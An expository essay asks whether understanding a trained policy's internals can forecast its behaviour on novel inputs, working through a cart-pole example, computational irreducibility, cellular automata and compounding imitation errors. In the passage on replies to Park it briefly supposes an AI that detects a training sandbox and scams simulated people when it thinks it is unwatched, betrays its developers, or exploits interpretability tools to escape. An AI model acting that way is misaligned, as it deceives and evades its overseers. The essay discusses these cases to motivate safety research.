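# Whether understanding a policy can predict novel behaviour without running it

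## What it means to predict a policy without running it

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. A thermostat has a policy that a person wrote, such as switching on the heating below 19 degrees. Modern AI systems get their policies from training instead. Developers choose a network and a training procedure, the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does well, and nobody writes the rule down. People usually find out what such a policy will do in a situation by running it there and watching. That can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and there are always more situations than anyone can try. The alternative is to study how the policy works and deduce from that what it will do in a new situation.

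Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained networks, and some researchers in the field include prediction in their definition of its aim. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers disagree about how much can be achieved this way. Some of the disagreement is real, and some arises because people use "predict", "novel" and "without running it" to mean different things.

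### Policies, networks and rollouts

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes a policy as a function π(a | s, θ), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s, where θ is a list of learned numbers, the network's weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every input. Computing one output from one input is called a forward pass, and it yields one action or a set of probabilities from which to draw one.

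A rollout consists of many forward passes. The policy acts, the action changes the environment, the environment supplies the next observation, and the cycle repeats. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats a language model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. "Running" a policy can mean a single forward pass or a whole rollout. These pose different problems for a forecaster because in a rollout the policy helps determine its own later inputs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that most of what the field knows concerns a single step.

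### A network that balances a pole

The following invented example uses Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard exercise in which a cart on a track carries a hinged pole. At each step the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. An attempt starts with the pole within about 3° of upright. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

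Suppose a network of 10,000 weights has learned to do this well. In training, the pole was almost always within 4° of upright and turning no faster than 10° per second. What will the network do when the pole is 9° from upright?

Interpretability researchers have roughly three ways to look inside. They can read the weights and see which inputs connect strongly to which outputs. They can read the activations, recording them over many ordinary states and looking for one that tracks something recognisable. And they can ablate, meaning that they disable or neutralise part of the network, for instance by fixing an activation at its average value, and see what changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes in this way, because an activation that merely correlates with a behaviour may do nothing to produce it.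 In the pole network, say, the weights on the cart's position and velocity turn out to be small, one activation rises and falls with a particular mixture of the pole's lean and speed, and ablating that activation makes the network push the same way regardless of the pole. The researchers conclude that the network implements this rule:

push right if lean + 0.5 × speed is above zero, and otherwise push left,

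with lean in degrees and speed in degrees per second, both positive to the right. This is a mechanistic description: an account of the computation inside the network that produces its behaviour.

Suppose the pole is in a state well outside training, leaning 9° right but swinging back left at 20° per second. The sum is 9 − 10 = −1, so the forecast is a push to the left. Someone who had only watched the network push towards the side the pole leans to might well have predicted a push to the right. If the pole swings back at only 10° per second, the sum is 9 − 5 = 4 and the forecast is a push to the right.

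Each forecast takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, while a forward pass takes roughly 10,000 multiplications. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of effort: working out one action by hand, which it approximates by computing time, and reading the whole policy, which it approximates by the policy's size in bytes. For example, a large decision tree takes a long time to read but little time to use, since each decision follows a single branch.

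But the time the rule saves on a single state hardly matters. A computer finishes a forward pass through 10,000 weights almost instantly, while the study that found the rule may have taken a week, and Barez and colleagues rightly list researcher time among the resources mechanistic analysis requires. The rule doesn't save much on a rollout either, because it supplies each push but somebody still has to compute how the cart and pole respond 500 times.

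The rule is useful for proving statements about many states at once. If the pole leans right and is falling further right, both terms are positive, so their sum is positive and the policy pushes right. This one line of algebra proves the conclusion for infinitely many states. Sampling (running the policy on many randomly drawn inputs and averaging) could only make it likely.

The forecast assumes that the network follows the rule exactly, but the network only approximates it. Suppose the network's internal score differs from lean + 0.5 × speed by at most 0.3 on familiar states. The forecast is then reliable there when the sum is more than 0.3 from zero, and unreliable when it is closer. But the researchers measured the 0.3 only on familiar states, so the error may be larger on new ones. For example, the part of the network carrying speed might flatten out beyond 15° per second, since nothing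 in training required it to track anything faster. At 9° and −20° per second, the network's score would then be 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, and it would push right where the forecast was left. Inputs that the rule leaves out can also cause errors. If the cart's position adds 0.4 to the score per unit of distance, the effect stays under 0.2 while the cart is within half a unit of the centre, but grows to more than 0.9 near the end of the track. Further checks on familiar states would not expose either fault, although a careful reading of the weights might.

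In a rollout, one wrong push also leads to a state that the forecaster did not expect, and later forecasts start from that state. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) warn in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that small errors in pole balancing quickly compound into failure. But on a version of the task with 100 possible actions, they trained a simple linear policy to imitate a network, and its performance was close to the network's.

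However, a rule that matches a network's performance may not describe how the network works. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) found a single rule with two conditions that earns the maximum score on this task, matching a network of over 30,000 parameters. They found the rule by evolutionary search rather than extracting it from the network, so the tie shows that a short rule is enough for the task, but not whether the network uses one. Their rule pushes right only if the pole's angle and angular velocity both exceed certain thresholds. When the pole is 2° to the left and swinging right at 20° per second, their rule pushes left, while the invented rule gives −2 + 10 = 8 and pushes right. Policies that perform equally well can still act differently in particular states, so predicting a given network's actions requires evidence about that network.

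### What counts as not running it

Under the strictest reading, the researcher may use only the network's weights and may not pass any input through it. They derive the pole rule on paper by tracing how the four observed numbers combine to produce the output. Mechanistic estimates are meant to meet this standard. They are numbers that describe a network's behaviour and are deduced from its structure rather than from sampled runs.

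Under a looser reading, the researcher may run the policy any number of times on familiar inputs. They may record and ablate its internals while the pole stays within 4°, but must then forecast its behaviour at 9° without running it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) worked under this restriction in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings perfectly, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. They used internals recorded on familiar strings to forecast which rule a model would follow on strings where the two disagree.

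One can also feed the novel input into the network and read the activations before the output appears. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor, about 5% of the size of the image classifier it monitors, that checks the classifier's activations for signs of error. But these signs lie in how activations change from early to late layers, so the classifier must do most of its computation before the monitor can detect them. The monitor is a useful alarm, but its output is hardly a forecast if a forecast of behaviour on novel inputs must be made before running the policy on them.

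The last possibility is to run a simpler stand-in for the policy. The pole rule becomes a stand-in when somebody programs it into a simulator. This method works only if the stand-in still matches the policy on data unlike the data researchers used to build or check it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that it may not. They compressed part of the attention mechanism of a small transformer (the part that determines which earlier symbols it draws on) to as few as four dimensions. The compressed version made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but its predictions differed considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly.

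Prediction is most interesting, and demanding, when a researcher has only the policy's weights or only its runs on familiar inputs. A researcher who already has the novel input can usually complete the forward pass and look at the action without carrying it out. A forecast offers something a run does not when nobody can write the input down in advance, or when there are too many inputs to try.

### Novel inputs and novel behaviour

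Almost every input is new in a trivial sense. The pole network has probably never received a lean of exactly 2.317° with a speed of −4.08° per second, but it has received thousands of states on either side, and its behaviour on those is a good guide to its behaviour on this one.

A lean of 9° is different, and so is a longer pole or a stronger motor, because the whole distribution of inputs has shifted. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and familiar ones in-distribution. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) notes that "out-of-distribution" has several definitions and uses it to mean images of things that an image classifier has no category for, such as microscope slides. Inputs can also be nearer to or further from the training data. Friedman and colleagues tested their bracket models on known patterns with the bracket types changed, then on new patterns, then on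 deeper nesting than any in training. They also took models trained on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

The hardest behaviour to predict is a kind that the policy has never shown. For example, the pole network might start pushing steadily towards the centre when it nears the end of its track, whatever the pole does. Li and colleagues found a real case. A few of their models judged novel strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. The models could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where they scored at least 99%, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Someone who knew only the models' outputs on familiar strings would have had no hint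 of it.

### Exact and coarse predictions

An exact prediction specifies the particular action or output, for example that the network will push left when the pole is at 9° and moving at −20° per second. For a language model, it would specify the next token or the full text of an answer. A coarse prediction specifies a property of behaviour, for example that the network will keep the pole up for 500 steps, or that it will fail from fewer than 1% of starting positions. Li and colleagues made coarse predictions when they forecast which rule a model would follow.

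Coarse predictions are often easier than exact ones because many small errors do not affect them. A network that gets a few states wrong in the thin band around zero may still balance the pole, while an exact forecast of all 500 pushes would fail at the first such state. But a coarse prediction can be far harder than an exact one. For example, Sharkey and colleagues discuss the hope of showing that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. This claim is coarse, but a single counterexample anywhere would refute it.

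### The question in a testable form

Machine learning researchers often call any output of a model a "prediction". Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish this from prediction in the scientific sense, a statement about what should happen under given conditions that the facts could contradict. The scientific sense is the relevant one here. Lee, Liu and colleagues ask that claims about a network's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four common families of interpretability methods and find that none yet meets all three standards.

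It is better to ask which forecasts succeed, for which inputs, with how much effort and how reliably, because "Can understanding predict behaviour?" is too vague to test. For the pole network, an answer that someone could check in an afternoon might be that, after a week of study, a person can predict the direction of the push for any lean up to 12°, using three arithmetic operations per state, and be correct in 97% of states.

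There are five main positions on the general question, two of which are objections. One objection is that trained policies may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can compute their later states substantially faster than by simulating them step by step. The other is that behaviour depends on so many details of context that a description accurate in one setting will mislead in the next. By contrast, some researchers expect that many policies, like the pole network, do something much simpler than their number of weights suggests, so a short description of the mechanism will carry over to new inputs. Others would calculate quantities such as a failure rate directly from the weights, without producing a description that a person can read. Still others would ignore the mechanism, work out what goal a policy pursues, and predict that it will do whatever best serves that goal.

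## The argument from computational irreducibility

Some processes have shortcuts that let us predict their outcome without simulating every step. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of gas planets, whose orbits astronomers predict from Kepler's laws without tracking individual gas molecules. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complicated processes have no such shortcut, and he called those without one computationally irreducible. If a trained policy acting in the world is computationally irreducible, then forecasting its exact behaviour can't take much less computation than running it, however well we understand its parts.

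### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1 among 0s, the two rules produce these rows, each centred on the starting cell:

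| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut because it only adds. A new cell is 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, which means that their sum is odd, so each new cell is that sum modulo 2 (its remainder on division by 2). Each entry in Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two above it. The cell x places to the right of the start at step t is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) modulo 2 if t + x is even, and 0 if t + x is odd. At step 4, the coefficients 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 become 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 modulo 2. Putting a 0 between each adjacent pair gives the last row in the table.

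Lucas' theorem shows whether C(n, k) is odd without calculating these huge coefficients. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of k also appears in that of n. For the cell 40 places to the right at step 1,000, k = (1,000 + 40)/2 = 520, which is 512 + 8, while 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Both 512 and 8 appear in the sum for 1,000, so the cell is 1. Two places further right, k = 521 = 512 + 8 + 1, and the sum for 1,000 does not include 1, so the cell is 0. Simulating every row up to step 1,000 would take about a million updates. At step one million, the simulation needs about a trillion updates, while the shortcut only requires comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits.

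Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. In arithmetic modulo 2, its new cell is left + centre + right + (centre × right). Under Rule 90, one can follow the effect of each starting 1 separately and add up the results. This method fails for Rule 30 because the product makes the effects interact.

Even simple questions about Rule 30 are hard to answer. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that it does not become periodic in its first billion steps, and offered a prize for settling whether it ever does. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never becomes constant, but whether it ever starts repeating with a period of two or more is still an open question.

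But parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives direct formulas for diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge. On the eighth diagonal, the cell at step n is C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) modulo 2, which repeats every 32 steps. Somebody still has to construct the formula first, and Nersissian proved that the periods grow without limit on deeper diagonals. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so these formulas don't give a shortcut for it.

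### A formal definition

"No faster than simulation" needs a careful definition, because for any single step number the fastest program just prints the stored answer. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) therefore consider how the running time of one program that produces the nth state for every n grows with n, ignoring constant factors. Computing row n of Rule 90 directly takes time proportional to n, while simulating it takes time proportional to n². For Rule 30, they know of no method whose running time grows more slowly than n².

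Wolfram's idea also included the claim that a predictor has to pass through all the intermediate states. Taken literally this is too strict, because a program could pass through slightly disguised versions of them and save no work. Zwirn and Delahaye deal with this in three steps, writing f(n) for the nth state:

1. A simulator is a program that, given n, produces f(1), f(2) and so on in order up to f(n).
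2. An approximate simulator produces other data r₁, r₂ and so on, from which a fixed second program can recover each f(i). The recovery must take negligible time compared with the average time that the fastest simulator spends on one step.
3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it for all n is an approximate simulator.

They then prove that no program can be faster than the fastest simulator of an irreducible process by more than a constant factor. If a program could, it would by definition be an approximate simulator, so adding the n recoveries would turn it into a true simulator. Each recovery takes negligible time compared with one step, so all n together take negligible time compared with the whole simulation, and the resulting simulator would be faster than the fastest one.

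Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later loosened the definition so that a process can count as irreducible if the condition holds for infinitely many n, rather than for all n. Otherwise, inserting a constant 1 after every state could make an irreducible process reducible.

Nobody has proved that any process meets the definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes the existence of irreducible functions as an open mathematical problem. Rule 30 is only a candidate, and so is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, think Wolfram's principle can be read as the claim that in general nobody knows a shortcut. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives much less reason to stop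 looking for a shortcut.

A process can also look irreducible because people have described it badly. Zwirn's 2013 paper cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with predictable rules and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. A list of a network's weights may be a bad description in the same way.

Weak emergence is a similar idea in philosophy. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau applied the term to a property of a whole system that follows from its parts and their interactions but can be derived only by simulating them. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, one arrangement of cells sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps. Zwirn thinks people could discover this only by running the game, even though only the rules for single cells are at work. He argues that the lack of a shortcut, unlike the surprise, does not depend on the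 observer.

Krumm and Müller go further and conjecture that exact prediction usually requires a near-exact copy of the process, even when the predictor has unlimited time. If they are right, predicting a policy's behaviour exactly would typically amount to running the policy. They have not proved the conjecture, and they say that even finding the right formal statement is difficult.

### Park's argument about AI

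In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park applies computational irreducibility to AI and argues against relying on a network's internals to predict whether a highly capable future system will be dangerous.

Park starts from the claim that predicting behaviour means predicting an agent interacting with an environment, and that the two together form a complex system. He thinks biology is the best comparison for large networks, because training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that nobody designed.

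Park then argues that such systems are plausibly irreducible. He relies on the ecologists Beckage and colleagues, who give three reasons why ecosystems are hard to predict: nobody can list in advance which features of a niche will matter, communities of species are complex, and ecosystems can enter states that have never existed before. Ecologists struggle, for instance, to predict what an invasive species will do in a new place, even though they can often explain it afterwards. Park says the same three factors seem likely to apply to advanced AI.

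He concludes that, if so, the most efficient way to predict an agent's behaviour is to run it in the exact environment in question, and knowing its internals offers no shortcut.

Park makes an exception for coarse models. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, even though they can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap. He expects such forecasts to hold in new conditions if the model's basic assumptions are sound, but also to be narrow. Most give only a direction, such as higher turnout at elections held during a crisis. Fisher's principle, which predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have equal numbers of male and female offspring, is a famous exception because it gives a number. Park would therefore base safety plans on simple models, for example by using game theory to decide which actions to make available to an AI.

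Park offers the Human Brain Project as a warning. This $1.6 billion European project set out to simulate a human brain from individual neurons up. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted it, and it fell far short of its aim, a failure he blames on irreducibility.

This is a poor example for his purpose. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but the project was trying to build the full simulation, which is the one method irreducibility leaves open. The newspaper report that Park quotes gives other reasons for the revolt: the project had sidelined cognitive scientists, and critics thought a large simulation was premature. With a neural network, by contrast, anyone who has the weights already has a perfect simulation.

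### Replies to Park

Several readers replied under the post, and Park answered most of them. Erik, the first to reply, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it. But he said that people mostly want coarse predictions, and that details of the mechanism might supply them. Suppose researchers find a computation that appears to check whether the AI is still in a training sandbox. They change its result, and the AI starts trying to scam the simulated people around it. The researchers have then learned something very important without predicting any particular action. Erik admitted that the story was unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in irreducibility to rule it out. (He also pointed out that someone who roughly knows how the game-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win without predicting its moves.)

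Park replied that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find such a fact quickly. He preferred to make experiments safer, as biologists do when they handle dangerous viruses in high-security labs. He also worried that an AI might exploit interpretability tools to escape. Erik answered that some experiments can't be made safe in this way. To test whether an AI would betray its developers given a real chance, they must either give it that chance or fool it into thinking it has one.

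Beth, another commenter, objected that Park's argument would also rule out predicting humans, who are complex agents in complex environments. Yet people predict each other all the time from goals, habits and knowledge. Park said he completely agreed, and that his main point had been how hard it is to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. This is a large concession, because if goals predict behaviour well, then people and their surroundings aren't irreducible in any sense that prevents useful forecasts, and the remaining problem is the practical one of finding an AI's goals from its internals.

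Park defended a narrower claim, that any theory linking internals to intent rests on assumptions researchers have checked only in the environments they could test, so nothing guarantees that it will hold elsewhere. Another commenter replied that Park sometimes asks for forecasts that are likely to be valid and sometimes for guaranteed ones. Hardly anyone expects guarantees outside fundamental physics. Every other science uses coarse models, which work well in new conditions in chemistry and badly in ecology. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are as repeatable as those in chemistry.

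The same commenter also raised what may be the most damaging objection, that predictability comes in degrees, while calling a system "irreducible" treats it as either predictable or not. In Rule 30, for example, the eighth diagonal has a short formula, but no one knows a short formula for the centre column. Park did not answer this objection in the thread.

Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, listed reasons why networks should be much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's wiring, learning algorithm and training data. They can read every weight and activation exactly, alter any of them, and repeat the experiment on identical copies. Neuroscientists may train mice for months and then record from a tiny fraction of the relevant cells. Park had argued in the post that easier access would speed up progress only moderately, because it leaves irreducibility in place. In the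 replies he said his main point was that he doubted interpretability would advance fast enough. Esben, another commenter, observed that a claim about speed is a different argument from a claim of impossibility. It is also more modest, because research progress could prove it wrong but could not overcome a true impossibility.

One reader defended Park by arguing that the network is only part of what matters, because its actions change the world, which changes its later inputs, and no computer can represent that whole system. This is a good reason to doubt long, exact forecasts of rollouts, but it doesn't show that the policy itself is hard to describe. The pole network's rule fitted on one line, although it saved little work in predicting a rollout.

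Park's advice to run the agent in the exact environment also can't be followed in some of the cases that matter most. He uses the example of a world in which somebody has broken RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, to show that theories about internals may fail. But researchers can't build that world to test an AI in it, so they have to choose between an uncertain forecast and no forecast.

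For his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained very simple systems, some closely related to cellular automata, and found that they could learn tasks in ways he could not summarise. He suggests that training combines pieces of irreducible computation that happen to perform the task. This supports Park's view that trained systems may lack a tidy mechanism, although the lack of a visible explanation in small systems doesn't establish that large networks have none.

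### Coarse forecasts of complicated automata

Cellular automata allow a direct test of how much remains predictable when one discards detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single symbol, which loses information. They then looked for a simpler rule that predicts the symbols. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising had to give the same result as summarising first and running the simpler rule for one step.

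Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The resulting values follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

One can check the reason by hand. Rule 146 produces a 1 only from the patterns 111, 100 and 001. Trying the possibilities shows that three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s, which can come only from seven, and so on. Three adjacent 1s at step t therefore require a run of at least 3 + 2t in the starting row. If the longest run of 1s in that row has 30 cells, three adjacent 1s never appear from step 14 onwards. One can make this forecast for infinitely many steps and a vast number of starting rows without running any of them.

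Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Rule 154 behaves simply, so failing to find a coarse version by this method isn't a reliable sign that a rule is complex.

Their boldest conclusion, that irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarse level, has weaker support than the count suggests. They treat Rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal, but Zwirn considers its irreducibility still unproven. Their predictable summary of Rule 110 is also trivial. It marks only the pattern 01010, which the rule never produces, so it is blank after the first step. Their summary of Rule 146 is more informative, but nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

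Their method did not work on Rule 30, but a different kind of coarse forecast does. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if independent fair coin tosses set the starting cells, every cell is 1 with probability exactly ½ at every later step. The paper's proof uses a lemma that is false in general, since it implies that a coin toss added to itself modulo 2 is random, but that sum is always 0. The result is still correct and can be proved by counting predecessors. In a row that leads to a given stretch of cells, the two rightmost cells can take any values, and the rule then fixes the others from right to left. Every stretch therefore has exactly four predecessors, so all patterns of the same length stay equally likely. This gives the exact average over random starts but does not help predict the centre column that grows from a single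 1.

### Undecidability and hardness

Some proven limits on prediction don't depend on Wolfram's conjecture. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Neither result shows that it is impossible to decide whether a particular network will behave well, because both rule out only an algorithm that works for every program.

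Neither theorem applies to a single forward pass of a fixed network. A forward pass has a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. Computers also store each input with a limited number of digits, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and the question is decidable in principle by checking them all. If each of the pole network's four inputs is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

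The theorems become relevant when a policy runs in a loop with no limit on its steps or memory. An agent that can write notes, read them back and run programs can in principle carry out any computation, so no general method can decide whether it will ever take a given action. Even systems with very simple rules can have this property. In the Game of Life, for example, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

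A time limit makes the question decidable again, but answering it may still take a long time. Krumm and Müller describe an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd about agents that must decide within a time T. If some method could always forecast such decisions in less time, somebody could build an agent that applies the method to itself and does the opposite, so the forecast would be wrong. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent. This rules out a fast method that works on all agents, but leaves open whether a fast method exists for a particular one.

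Researchers have also proved hardness results for neural networks themselves. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) considers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It shows that checking whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty comes from the number of ways the units can be switched on or off, which can be as high as 2³⁰⁰ for 300 units. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It proves that many versions of this search are intractable, several of them even when an approximate answer would do, although some more modest versions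 are tractable.

These are worst-case results. Researchers prove them by showing that some networks encode very hard puzzles, which leaves open whether training tends to produce such networks. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of trained networks with 300 ReLUs, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, because their method discarded most of the combinations without examining them.

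A better algorithm also made the search for coarse versions of automata much faster. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, estimated that the original brute-force search would take about 10²⁷ years for blocks of seven cells. By abandoning each line of search as soon as it led to a contradiction, they finished the search on an ordinary laptop and found 56 coarse versions that the earlier search had missed.

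## The argument that behaviour depends too much on context

A forecast can take much less computation than a run and still be wrong, as the pole rule's forecast was once the network's speed signal flattened out. Unlike Park's argument, the objection from context is that a shortcut exists but may not hold in a new situation. Small mismatches may build up over a rollout until the forecast no longer matches the actual trajectory. Or the mechanism may work differently on new inputs, so that the forecast is wrong from the first step.

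### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a description predicts each of a policy's actions with 99% accuracy, and its errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it matches a whole 100-step trajectory is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. For a 50% chance of matching all 1,000 steps, the description would need about 99.93% accuracy per action.

Assuming that errors are independent is crude. Real errors cluster, for instance in the thin band around zero where the pole rule is unreliable, so some trajectories will avoid them. But one wrong action also throws off the forecasts that follow, as in the pole example.

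How much this matters depends on whether small differences grow. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, so a gap of size d becomes roughly d × e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is positive. If the gap doubles at every step, a difference of one millionth reaches 1 after 20 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps.

Errors can also build up without chaos. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn by copying an expert's actions. Their result carries over to forecasting, because a description run in a simulator acts as an imitator, with the policy as its expert. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε per step in states that the expert visits, and the loss at each of T steps is at most 1. At each step, the imitator has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. It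 may then reach states where nobody has measured its accuracy, and do badly for the rest of the trajectory. Since the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and add a loss of up to T, the expected extra loss is at most T²ε.

If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 1 for 100 steps and 100 for 1,000 steps, so a trajectory ten times as long can have a hundred times the cost. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 100 at 100 steps, which is the largest possible cost, so the bound is uninformative.

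*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do at first grow as the bound describes. A program predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. A program with a 1% error rate makes one mistake in 100 steps on average if it is given the correct previous output each time. When it has to use its own previous output, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps and about 475 in 1,000, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

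### When feedback corrects errors

Many policies steer towards a target, and steering can pull trajectories back together. Suppose the gap between the forecast and the real trajectory is multiplied by a at each step, and new errors then add 0.1. If a is 1.1, the gap after 100 steps is nearly 14,000. If a is 0.9, it never exceeds 1. A pole left alone behaves like the first case, since it falls away from upright faster the further it leans. With a good controller, the pole behaves more like the second. Two controllers may differ in many individual pushes and still both keep the pole near upright.

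Ross and colleagues prove a version of this. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. If the expert gets back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 5, ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 50.

However, ε now has to be the error rate in states that the imitator itself reaches, and measuring it requires asking the expert what it would do there. The proposed training method, DAgger, does this and adds the answers to the training data. For a forecaster, the equivalent is running the policy one step at a time on the states that the stand-in reaches, some of which will be novel. Because this involves running the policy, it is no longer a forecast, though it may be much safer than a real rollout.

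A stand-in's errors can grow quickly even when the real system is stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, yet the errors of a smooth imitator grow exponentially with the number of steps. In one part of the proof, the gap between two trajectories grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling, so it doubles about every 11 steps. A stand-in can match the policy closely on familiar states and still lack the small corrections that kept the policy stable.

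Compounding errors therefore make exact forecasts of long rollouts nearly impossible, but they are a much less serious problem for coarse forecasts. Some coarse forecasts are reliable even for a chaotic system such as the weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Coarse forecasts are most at risk near a boundary between outcomes. In pole balancing, for example, no push can recover the pole once it leans too far, so close to that angle a single wrong push can decide whether the attempt succeeds.

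### Descriptions that fit only familiar inputs

A description can also go wrong in a single step, without errors compounding over many, as the bracket models of Friedman and colleagues show. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten places back. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

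The compressed version of the second layer matched the original on familiar patterns but diverged on new ones. It seems to have kept mostly coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The original network also carried finer information, which it needed on the new patterns.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction, and a forecaster relying on it would have expected too few mistakes. Attention normally spreads over several earlier symbols, but Friedman and colleagues forced all of it onto the highest-scoring one. This version matched the original well on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often.

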